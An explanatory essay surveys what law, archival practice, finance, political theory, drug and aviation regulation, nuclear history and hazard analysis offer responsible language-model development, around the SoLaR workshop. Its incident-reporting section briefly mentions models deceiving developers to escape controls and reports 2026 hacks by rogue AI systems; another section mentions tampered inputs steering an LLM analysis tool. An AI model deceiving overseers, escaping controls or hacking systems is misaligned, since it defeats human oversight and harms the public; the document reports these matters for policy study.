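# What other disciplines can teach socially responsible language model development

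## What the SoLaR workshop asked for, and which disciplines answered

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. As these models have moved from research into ordinary use, their developers have run into problems that other professions have worked on for decades, such as who pays when a product injures someone, or how to find a dangerous fault before it causes an accident. The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop is one place where machine-learning researchers have asked those professions for help.

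The workshop first met on 16 December 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its twelve organisers included Usman Anwar, David Krueger, Samuel Bowman and Su Lin Blodgett. Their description on the NeurIPS site, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), encouraged "sociotechnical submissions from other disciplines such as philosophy, law, and policy" alongside technical work. They also invited an economist, Anton Korinek, to speak.

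SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) ends its list of topics with one that the 2023 description does not include, "Perspectives from other domains that can inform socially responsible LM development and deployment". It gives two papers as examples, one comparing technology companies with tobacco companies and the other on whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2025), issued when the workshop moved to COLM, a conference on language modelling, repeats the topic and both examples word for word. The organisers gave no further guidance on what would count as informing development. They also capped submissions at five pages, which is enough to propose a comparison with another field but leaves little room to test it.

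A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in practice. If a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, the model is one part of that system. The other parts include the patients who leave out relevant facts, the nurses who no longer take those calls, and any rule the hospital has about checking the answers. A safety evaluation measures an AI system's risks of harm, or the harm it has caused. It can cover only the model's answers, or also what patients and nurses do with them, which is where researchers from other disciplines have the most expertise.

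### Six disciplines and their questions

Suppose the chatbot tells a patient to double a dose, and the patient does.

Lawyers ask who is legally responsible for the harm and what care that party owed. Here it could be the developer, the hospital, or a firm in between that adapted the model. The question is harder when the model is an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as giving answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists who would be accountable in that case as an open problem.

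Economists ask who gains from a technology, who loses, and what incentives each party has as a result. If a developer loses nothing when its model gives a wrong dose, an economist will expect the developer to spend too little on preventing such errors.

Sociologists are interested in how a technology changes relations between groups. They would want to know which patients still get to talk to a nurse, and whether nursing loses status as a job once a website does part of it.

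Safety engineers try to work out how a whole system could fail before anyone is hurt. They are less concerned with a model's wrong output than with the lack of anyone who could have caught it.

Bioethicists ask what doctors and researchers owe to the people they treat or study. For example, they ask whether a patient knew that a machine was answering and agreed to it, and whether anyone without a stake in the project weighed the risks.

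Scholars in science and technology studies ask how a technology came to have its form. For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, they examine how people decided that those questions were a problem for a chatbot to solve, how they chose the tests it had to pass, and which alternatives they rejected.

The papers on the 2023 programme did not follow this list. Most of the sixty or so are purely machine learning papers, on ways to break a model's safeguards, attacks on privacy, and studies of a model's internal workings. Engineering-style hazard searches and bioethics are hard to find among them. Some papers did borrow from other fields, partly from unexpected ones. Two, on giving personality tests to models and on the voting rule implicit in preference learning, used methods from psychology and economics, and four others show how wide the range was. The following year, NeurIPS's *Socially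 Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) included posters on legal liability for AI agents, "reliance drills" for people who depend on AI systems, and a scale of occupational prestige.

### Training data as an archive

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers usually study such a collection as the cause of the model's later behavior. Desai, Jacobs and Card (2023) instead examined it as an archivist would in *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data*. They developed the argument at length with Pasquetto in a paper of the same title (Desai, Pasquetto et al., 2024).

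Archivists cannot keep everything, so they judge which documents to keep, a step they call appraisal. Appraisal limits the history anyone can write later, because rejected documents may not survive. Historians researching the lives of marginalised groups found these gaps, which the field calls the "silences" of the archives. Over decades, archivists learned to treat appraisal as an exercise of power. They record where material came from and why they kept or refused it, and some consult the people it describes.

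Builders of pretraining datasets also leave out most cultural material and gather the rest into stable, named collections that other people use to produce knowledge. Their filters, which they regard as engineering, are therefore acts of appraisal. WebText, the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, included web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI thus left the judgement of quality to Reddit voters. Another dataset, C4, excluded every document that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Desai and colleagues report that later investigators found the list let harmful language through and disproportionately removed text that mentions sexual minorities and text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English.

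Much of the argument rests on that investigation, which does not depend on archival theory. The archival comparison adds a reason to investigate the dataset and to care about it apart from any one model. BookCorpus shows why a dataset matters beyond a single model. Academic researchers built it for a model that compared sentences. Google's researchers reused it for BERT, an influential early language model, and several later models followed. Critics then found problematic content and probable copyright breaches in it. Its creators have stopped distributing it, but copies are still available elsewhere.

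Desai and colleagues draw on archival practice for advice about documentation, search tools and participation. They recommend recording why text was included or left out, as well as what the dataset contains, and building search tools that work like an archive's finding aids. They concede that datasets assembled by communities themselves may be impractical at this scale, so they suggest that communities help set the criteria and that software then apply them.

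Desai and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining datasets are not archives in the traditional sense, and they find no close archival parallel to one of the main technical worries, that the questions used to test a model may already be in its training data. Another gap in the analogy seems more serious. An archivist can attach a note to a hateful colonial document for the next reader to see, but a model's user never sees the document, so a note helps only if the developer finds a way for the note to affect training.

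Archivists and AI developers also have different incentives. Archivists work in a profession that expects documentation. For AI developers, the threat of lawsuits is a commonly cited reason for disclosing less about training data, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. The Pile, whose makers explained their choices more fully than most, disappeared from its official website after a copyright takedown notice. The advice to document is probably right, but AI developers lack the institutions that make archivists follow it.

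### Measures of risk from finance

An investor who compares two funds by how often each beats the other can overlook that one occasionally loses everything. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same mistake in how researchers rank models.

Their method starts by combining several automatic metrics, eight in the main example, into one score for each answer a model gives. They call this a metrics portfolio. Each model then has a whole distribution of scores, and the comparison looks at the bad end of it. Let Q(t) be the score below which a share t of the model's answers fall. The tail value at risk for a share p is

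TVaR(p) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt,

which is the average score over the worst share p of answers. If model A's value is at least as high as model B's for every p between 0 and 1, then A has second-order stochastic dominance over B. Economists care about this relation because it implies that anyone who likes higher scores and dislikes risk will prefer A, or at least not prefer B, whatever the exact strength of that dislike.

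In a made-up example, model A scores 0.70 on every answer, while model B scores 0.75 on nine answers in ten and zero on the tenth. B wins nine comparisons out of ten, yet A dominates it in the sense above. Something similar happened with a real model, Flan-T5. It came sixth when Nitsure and colleagues ranked models by average win rate, a common method, but close to last under all their other rankings.

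The mathematics applies fully to language models because the theorem holds for any numbers, but what the numbers mean is less certain. Investors want the return itself, whereas an automatic toxicity score is only a proxy for what a developer wants to avoid. The worst tenth of answers to a fixed set of test prompts may also be a poor guide to the worst answers in use, when some users deliberately seek them out. Nitsure and colleagues checked their rankings against scores that ChatGPT assigned and found that the two largely agreed, which is reassuring to the extent that one trusts ChatGPT as a judge.

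### Political theory and the word "alignment"

Researchers say they want to "align" models with human values, and hardly anyone objects. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) found this lack of objection suspicious in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word without fixed content that different groups can rally around, each supplying its own meaning. For Laclau, this emptiness also helps to keep a dominant order in place.

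The word can stay undefined only until somebody has to collect data, because the developer must then tell human raters what to reward. Kirk and colleagues separate the decision about what to measure from the decision about who defines it. The measure may be broad ("which answer do you prefer?") or specific (honesty, say). Under a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed guidelines and treats disagreement between raters as noise, while under a descriptive approach the raters use their own understanding and their disagreement is part of the finding. Google researchers took a specific, prescriptive approach when they defined safety through objectives from the company's own AI Principles. Another team called the judging of summaries "subjective" and, on the same page, described disagreement about it as noise.

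This classification is useful, but it owes less to Laclau than the title suggests. The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive comes from earlier work on labelling language data, by a group that included two of the same authors, Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen. Political theory contributed a suspicion of vague talk about alignment. Its stronger claim, that this vagueness serves those who already hold power, is only an analogy here, and sorting datasets into four categories could not confirm it.

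### Federal agencies as precedents

In *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Ezell and Loeb (2023) proposed oversight that continues after a model's release, with powers to monitor, investigate and respond, and looked for precedents in the practices of other federal agencies. Their reason was that the United States oversees AI sector by sector, but one general-purpose model can cause related harms in many sectors at once, and the cause may lie with a developer whom no sector's regulator supervises.

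Their premise is also the main difficulty with their precedents. Many regulators oversee products with a known purpose, and a language model has no single purpose. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends instead that regulators attend to the entire chain of risk in a given use, and not to AI systems alone. The two approaches can coexist, but they would have an investigator look in different places. At least one part of their proposal has had successors. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a system of adverse event reports like those in healthcare and transport, because many risks show up only after release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine case studies to work out how such a system might be designed.

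### What would support a borrowed lesson

Some lessons from other fields rest on a comparison, some on testing the field's method on an AI system, and some on observing what people, companies or models have done. These three kinds of lessons can fail in different ways.

A comparison has to show that the practice worked where it came from, which authors often take for granted, and that whatever made it work also applies to language models. The choice of cases also matters, because a writer who wants a strong regulator can always find an agency that did well. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to guard against this in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* by searching systematically across all US federal agencies. The archive paper, the paper on federal oversight and the political half of the paper on alignment all rely mainly on comparison.

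In a trial, the method has to reveal something that existing practice misses, and the finding has to be true. The finance paper meets the first condition with Flan-T5. To meet the second, someone would have to show that the models it ranks as risky do more harm in use. Archival advice could be tried too. A community could set the criteria for a toxicity filter, and researchers could train one model on the filtered data and another on the usual data, then compare them.

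Observational evidence has to come from people or systems that resemble the ones the lesson is about, and it has to rule out other explanations for the pattern. It also goes out of date quickly in this field. The C4 study showed what one word list did to one collection of web pages from April 2019. Only a new count would show whether the filters behind current models remove the same dialects.

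## Lessons drawn by comparison with other fields and industries

SoLaR's organisers offered two papers as examples, the tobacco comparison and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). The second paper warns about borrowing lessons from other fields. It argues that AI researchers took their publication norms from computer security without checking whether the two fields were alike.

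In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. The company called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code, arguing that attackers would build their own anyway and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before they publish.

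### Who gains from a published result

Shevlane and Dafoe study the offence-defence balance of knowledge, or whether publishing a piece of research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can use it. Using it takes attention, understanding and whatever else the attack requires, so a finished tool helps more people than an idea does. Attackers of middling skill therefore gain the most, because the most skilled would have found the result themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse that another group will publish soon anyway, and suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make.

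The same two factors apply to defenders. Three more matter for them: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, attackers might well have found it anyway, since such flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make. The maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Publishing such a flaw helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

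In a case reported in 2019, criminals used generated speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Software might detect generated speech, but someone would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train against a detector. Grover's team found that when they filtered its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards. Publishing a method for better voice imitation therefore gives moderately skilled fraudsters a new capability but does very little to help their victims.

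The problem of whether to publish findings that could be misused is older than AI. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

In an analysis they call preliminary, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They mainly consider deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing. Their framework is also not quantitative, and two people who make different guesses about attackers can reach opposite conclusions.

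In 2026, the leading American developers mostly sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. If users find a new misuse, the developer can change the model for everyone at once, much like a software patch. Other developers publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

A US executive order asks developers to give the government access to frontier models, the most capable general ones, before release, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The plan would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting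 plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this exemption is backwards, because checks before release matter most for models that cannot be patched afterwards, although weaker models are also less useful to attackers. The review covers models, so a researcher publishing a new method still relies mainly on the norms of the field.

### Drug approval

Approval regulation bars the sale or use of a product until a public authority has judged the evidence on it. The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, describes how the agency got this power. In 1937, S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required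 companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the agency only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug now begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before it gives the drug to people, according to AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, it must file an application containing the study design, the animal data, the lead investigator's qualifications and the consent of an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. Trials follow in several phases, eventually with thousands of patients. The company then submits all its results, and an FDA team takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. Monitoring continues after the drug is on sale.

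*Certified Safe* adapts the idea to AI, drawing mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to demonstrate each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it.

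Several facts favour the scheme. Few companies can afford to build such models, and those companies build them in similar stages and know far more about them than any government does. The evidence from aviation is weaker than it looks. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but that count leaves out the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017.

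The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter control of the industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA model* that the most transferable part of the model is how the FDA obtains and shares information. Drug companies must give the agency masses of internal documents, which it reworks for the public, whereas AI companies have reasons to disclose little. The institute draws lessons from the FDA without asking for a copy of it, and calls the question of whether to have an "FDA for AI" crude (AI Now Institute, 2024).

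The most direct criticism comes from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, who also co-wrote the 2023 proposal on federal oversight. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they identified four places where approval fits frontier models badly:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed compound, while developers keep updating a model and customers connect it to other software.
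- Nobody can list the possible harms, let alone put probabilities on them. A drug trial at least measures how often known side effects occur.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Many companies share the work of building, adapting and selling one system, so it is unclear who should apply.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of these obstacles.

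Timing is a further difficulty, because companies use their own models before selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) looked for industries that control products before sale. It reviewed drugs, medical devices, nuclear reactors and experimental aircraft, but gave most weight to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly and irreversibly. Rules in such fields often limit who may handle the material inside the organisation. Pathogen laboratories are therefore a better comparison than pharmacies when the concern is damage a model could cause before it is sold.

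Borrowing regulatory models from other industries is mostly theoretical in Washington for now. The White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) that the administration was considering an independent body modelled on Finra, through which American brokers regulate their own industry.

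### Incident reporting in aviation and in California

Aviation also has a system for learning from things that go wrong in use. Under the European Union's Regulation 376/2014, a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who notices a significant safety problem must report it to their employer within 72 hours. The employer has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The employer then analyses the event and, if it finds a risk, sends the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final ones normally within three months. Authorities pool the reports in a European database. Employers may not punish people for honest mistakes they report, but this protection excludes gross negligence and deliberate violations. The duty to report covers events in which nobody was hurt, which are far more common than crashes.

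California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million.

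The law as passed in 2025 defines such incidents narrowly. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of the model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

An airline would have to report many events that this definition leaves out. The difference soon mattered, because the law did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, as *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September. OpenAI, whose system was involved in one of the hacks, had already asked the state to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered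 state agencies to write new safety plans, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the next steps towards mandatory standards.

Widening the definition would bring the law closer to aviation, but outsiders would still have a harder time detecting problems with a model than with an aircraft. Passengers notice when an aircraft is in trouble, and controllers can see it on radar. The company may be the only one that knows when a model misbehaves internally.

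### A simulated market for AI tests

Medicine and aviation both use independent evaluation, mandatory disclosure, liability rules and information sharing between organisations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) say their computer simulation could test all four in the market for AI. So far they have no results on disclosure, liability or information sharing, and only a very small one on evaluator independence. Their main experiment is about whether the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for models, should be secret.

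The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers see published scores and decide what to improve. Language models control the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules control them in others. The researchers measure the gap between a model's published score and how well it serves the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches.

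Keeping questions secret should make a test harder to game, and in the runs with language models it shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. The gap widened on the clinical reasoning benchmark because that benchmark mainly tests knowledge, while its secret version in the simulation puts more weight on general reasoning. Developers had improved general reasoning more because other benchmarks rewarded it, so scores rose with no extra benefit to customers. The effect depends on scoring weights that the researchers set by hand, and they present it as a hypothesis to check on real leaderboards.

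In the small comparison that bears on independence, the evaluator sells developers extra attempts and an early look at new tests. If scores vary by chance with standard deviation σ around a mean μ, the best of N attempts will average roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N),

so a developer can buy a higher score without improving its model. Something like this has happened outside the simulation: Meta privately tried 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. In two simulated runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01. The market became slightly less concentrated in those runs and slightly more so in 30 pairs of rule-based runs, and neither change is established. Two runs are far too few to support a policy on evaluators' independence.

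Dave and colleagues concede that their analogies with medicine and aviation are imperfect, since AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

### Medical ethics without the medical profession

By 2019 at least 84 organisations and initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI. Many resembled the four principles that doctors learn: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that the resemblance was misleading, because AI development lacks four conditions that make medicine's principles work.

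Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI developers work for companies with shareholders. Through its long history, the medical profession has developed settled ideas of what a good doctor does. It also has tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and review boards. Doctors can be held to account by losing their licence to practise, while AI developers need no licence.

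Elizabeth Seger replied to this kind of criticism in a short commentary, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). Seger accepts that nobody can derive design rules from words like "fairness", but thinks that principles can influence a field's culture by changing what its members regard as part of their job. This is a fair answer to one of Mittelstadt's four points, because stated principles may help professional norms to form. It does little to answer the other three. For example, a developer who cares about users still has no legal duty to put them ahead of the employer.

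The history of medicine partly supports both views. American doctors had a code of ethics throughout the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to mandatory review boards. Principles alone had not protected the men, as Mittelstadt would expect, but a legislature was able to create the missing conditions. State reporting laws have begun to make AI companies slightly more accountable, but they don't create a duty to the individual user.

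### Forty-three lessons from nuclear history

Nuclear technology is probably the most popular comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched two academic databases, arXiv, and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz found 43 works and sorted them by problem: the early years of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

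Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI research, and governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Much of this criticism concerns proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most works that discuss the idea share these doubts.

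Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without supplying a template. It can supply concepts, such as the Cold War idea that neither side would attack if both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", where rival states are deterred from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. An analogy can also supply warnings. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord concluded from this that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time at the end. An analogy can also widen the range of options. In the 1940s governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not unthinkable.

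The reply is convincing for concepts, which we can judge by how well they describe AI, wherever they came from. It is weaker for warnings. Ord's warning holds only if secrets leak from AI companies much as they leaked from Los Alamos, which is itself a claim of similarity. As for wider options, the nuclear proposals that Hatz cites mostly failed, so their history shows that people can discuss such plans but provides little evidence about whether they would work. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so we cannot learn from the 43 works how often scholars study nuclear history and find nothing useful.

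Several of the reviewed authors acknowledge that they have only one case and cannot rerun it with a different policy. Drugs and aircraft offer more cases, but the technology improved while the rules tightened, so it is hard to tell which saved lives. Even a practice that clearly worked elsewhere might not help with AI. Comparison can suggest that developers should report near misses, but finding out whether the reports make models safer requires seeing what developers change after filing them, and California's first public summary is not due until 2027.

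## Methods from safety engineering and the social sciences tried on AI systems

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but safety engineers also use hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, before any accident happens. Researchers have tried two hazard analysis methods on AI systems, along with economists' theory of voting and the checks psychologists run on their own tests. These trials give results that others can examine, so the case for using a method depends less on whether AI resembles drugs or aircraft.

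### Two ways to look for hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. The analyst lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process and works out how each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, expected frequency, and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three scores and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot should refer any question about dosage to a nurse, but might miss one because the patient misspelled the drug. The hospital's team could score this failure 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, since nobody reads the conversations that the chatbot handles alone. Multiplying the scores gives 288. Sending a question about visiting hours to a nurse might score 2, 7 and 2, which gives 28. That order seems right, but a failure that could kill someone (10),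 is very rare (1) and is easy to notice (1) would get only 10, so a team shouldn't rely on the product alone. For a new model, the frequency score is also largely a guess.

In FMEA, analysts examine parts one at a time, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, they look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between the parts of a system, including people.

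The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here an injury to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a patient acting on a dose that no clinician has checked. They also draw a boundary around what they can change. The hospital can change the chatbot's instructions and the nurses' rota, but it can't retrain a model it rents from a developer.

Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set the chatbot's rules, the chatbot selects which conversations go to a nurse, and the nurse tells the patient what to take. Information should flow back along each line. In this hospital, nurses tell managers about the conversations they receive, but nobody tells managers about the conversations that never reach a nurse.

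In the third stage the analysts take each instruction and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "refer this patient to a nurse", they might write:

- The chatbot does not refer. A patient asks whether to take two tablets after missing one, and it answers by itself.
- It refers wrongly, for instance by sending the patient to the billing desk.
- It refers too late, when it has already suggested a dose.
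- It stops too soon, closing the transfer before a nurse picks up.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The developer may have updated the model without the hospital testing it again. Or the chatbot may have missed dosage questions for months without managers hearing of it, because nurses see only the questions it refers to them. The remedy is to have a nurse read a sample of the other conversations every week. A test of the model's accuracy would not have suggested this remedy, because the fault is in how the hospital passes on information.

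### What the trials of hazard analysis found

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. The researchers spent about five minutes each explaining failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), with a car tyre as the example, and system theoretic process analysis (STPA), with a new surgical technique, then asked for first impressions. The practitioners liked the structure, which their own methods often lacked, but worried that both methods assume a known use, while a language model has many. Several doubted that companies that reward teams for launching products would make time for the work, and one product manager thought it would require hiring "an entirely new type of person". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they tried it.

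Neither method can settle whether a judgement should be automated at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which would still raise that question even if hazard analysis made it marginally safer.

The following year, in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or manage such systems. They then used each method to analyse three stages, which were the preparation of training data, the combination of the generator with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. Each of these six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, and together they identified more than 50 potential hazards and failures.

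Some of these were about the data. A filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, making the generator less useful to artists from those groups. Others were about the company. The ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see what the image filter blocks. An evaluation of the model alone would be unlikely to find either kind of problem.

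Rismani and colleagues believed that the point about new English words was novel. It is at least plausible, because the investigation of the C4 dataset had already found that a different filter removed text in minority dialects. Their general check on the results was weaker. They compared their list with the existing literature, but this could hardly have counted against the list, since a match counts as confirmation and a hazard that nobody has mentioned counts as a discovery. They concede that full validation is hard before the failures have happened, and that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

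In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into a guide for AI called PHASE. They developed it using three systems: a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give each patient, and image generators. PHASE keeps STPA's four stages but changes how analysts apply them. Analysts consider losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury. They draw boundaries around the process of building or using a model, since developers choose the data but do not directly choose what the model learns from it. They also account for changes in a system's role. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis alert, the alert in effect controls the doctors, although its designers meant it as advice. Finally, analysts look for hazards that appear when someone retrains a model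 or puts it to a new use.

The method might be worth the effort because an audit could find the sepsis alert acceptably accurate while a doctor who misunderstands it still orders the wrong test. Rismani and colleagues also tried the guide on students in a graduate course and revised it in response. However, none of their three systems is a language model. Two analysts who make different assumptions can also identify different hazards, so Rismani and colleagues suggest using several analysts and comparing their lists.

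Engineers have begun to use language models to draft STPA analyses, but such a tool can itself be unsafe, for example if it cites a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool of this kind that they had built. They identified hazards such as a report emailed with unresolved errors, or a tampered description that steers the analysis. From the analysis they derived 21 principles for what the tool writes, such as considering all four kinds of unsafe instruction, and eight for the software around it, such as logging every call to the model.

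They then wrote 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and graded the answers from 0 to 2. With the 21 principles in its instructions, the tool's average rose from 1.03 to 1.85. With a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest instead, the average was 1.05. Adding the eight other principles made no measurable difference, which the researchers expected, since a single prompt doesn't test whether software keeps a log. They also report that a jump they had found earlier in how many of the principles the tool's analysis covered disappeared when they repeated the experiment with less randomness.

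The improvement is large, but it's unclear how much of it is due to STPA. Many of the 21 principles amount to analyzing carefully and not inventing sources, which is exactly what the prompts tested. An experienced engineer might have quickly written a similar list without STPA, but the experiment didn't test such a list. It compared the principles only with a generic list and with no list.

None of these studies shows that hazard analysis led to fewer harms. The studies by Rismani and co-authors record opinions or hazards found, and Tetteh's measures how a tool responds to test prompts. Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the question, because makers of cars and medical devices adopted these methods along with new regulation, which makes the effects hard to separate. A developer could have one product team use STPA and another its usual review, then count the serious faults that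 outside testers find in each product. Until someone does this, the best argument for the method is that it takes only ten or twelve hours, which is little time for a product that millions of people will use, even if it finds only one hazard that the team had missed.

### Personality tests and construct validity

Psychologists can't observe extraversion directly, so they have to show that a questionnaire about it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. Personality tests for language models, one of the subjects on SoLaR's 2023 programme, illustrate the risk of borrowing a test without checking its construct validity again.

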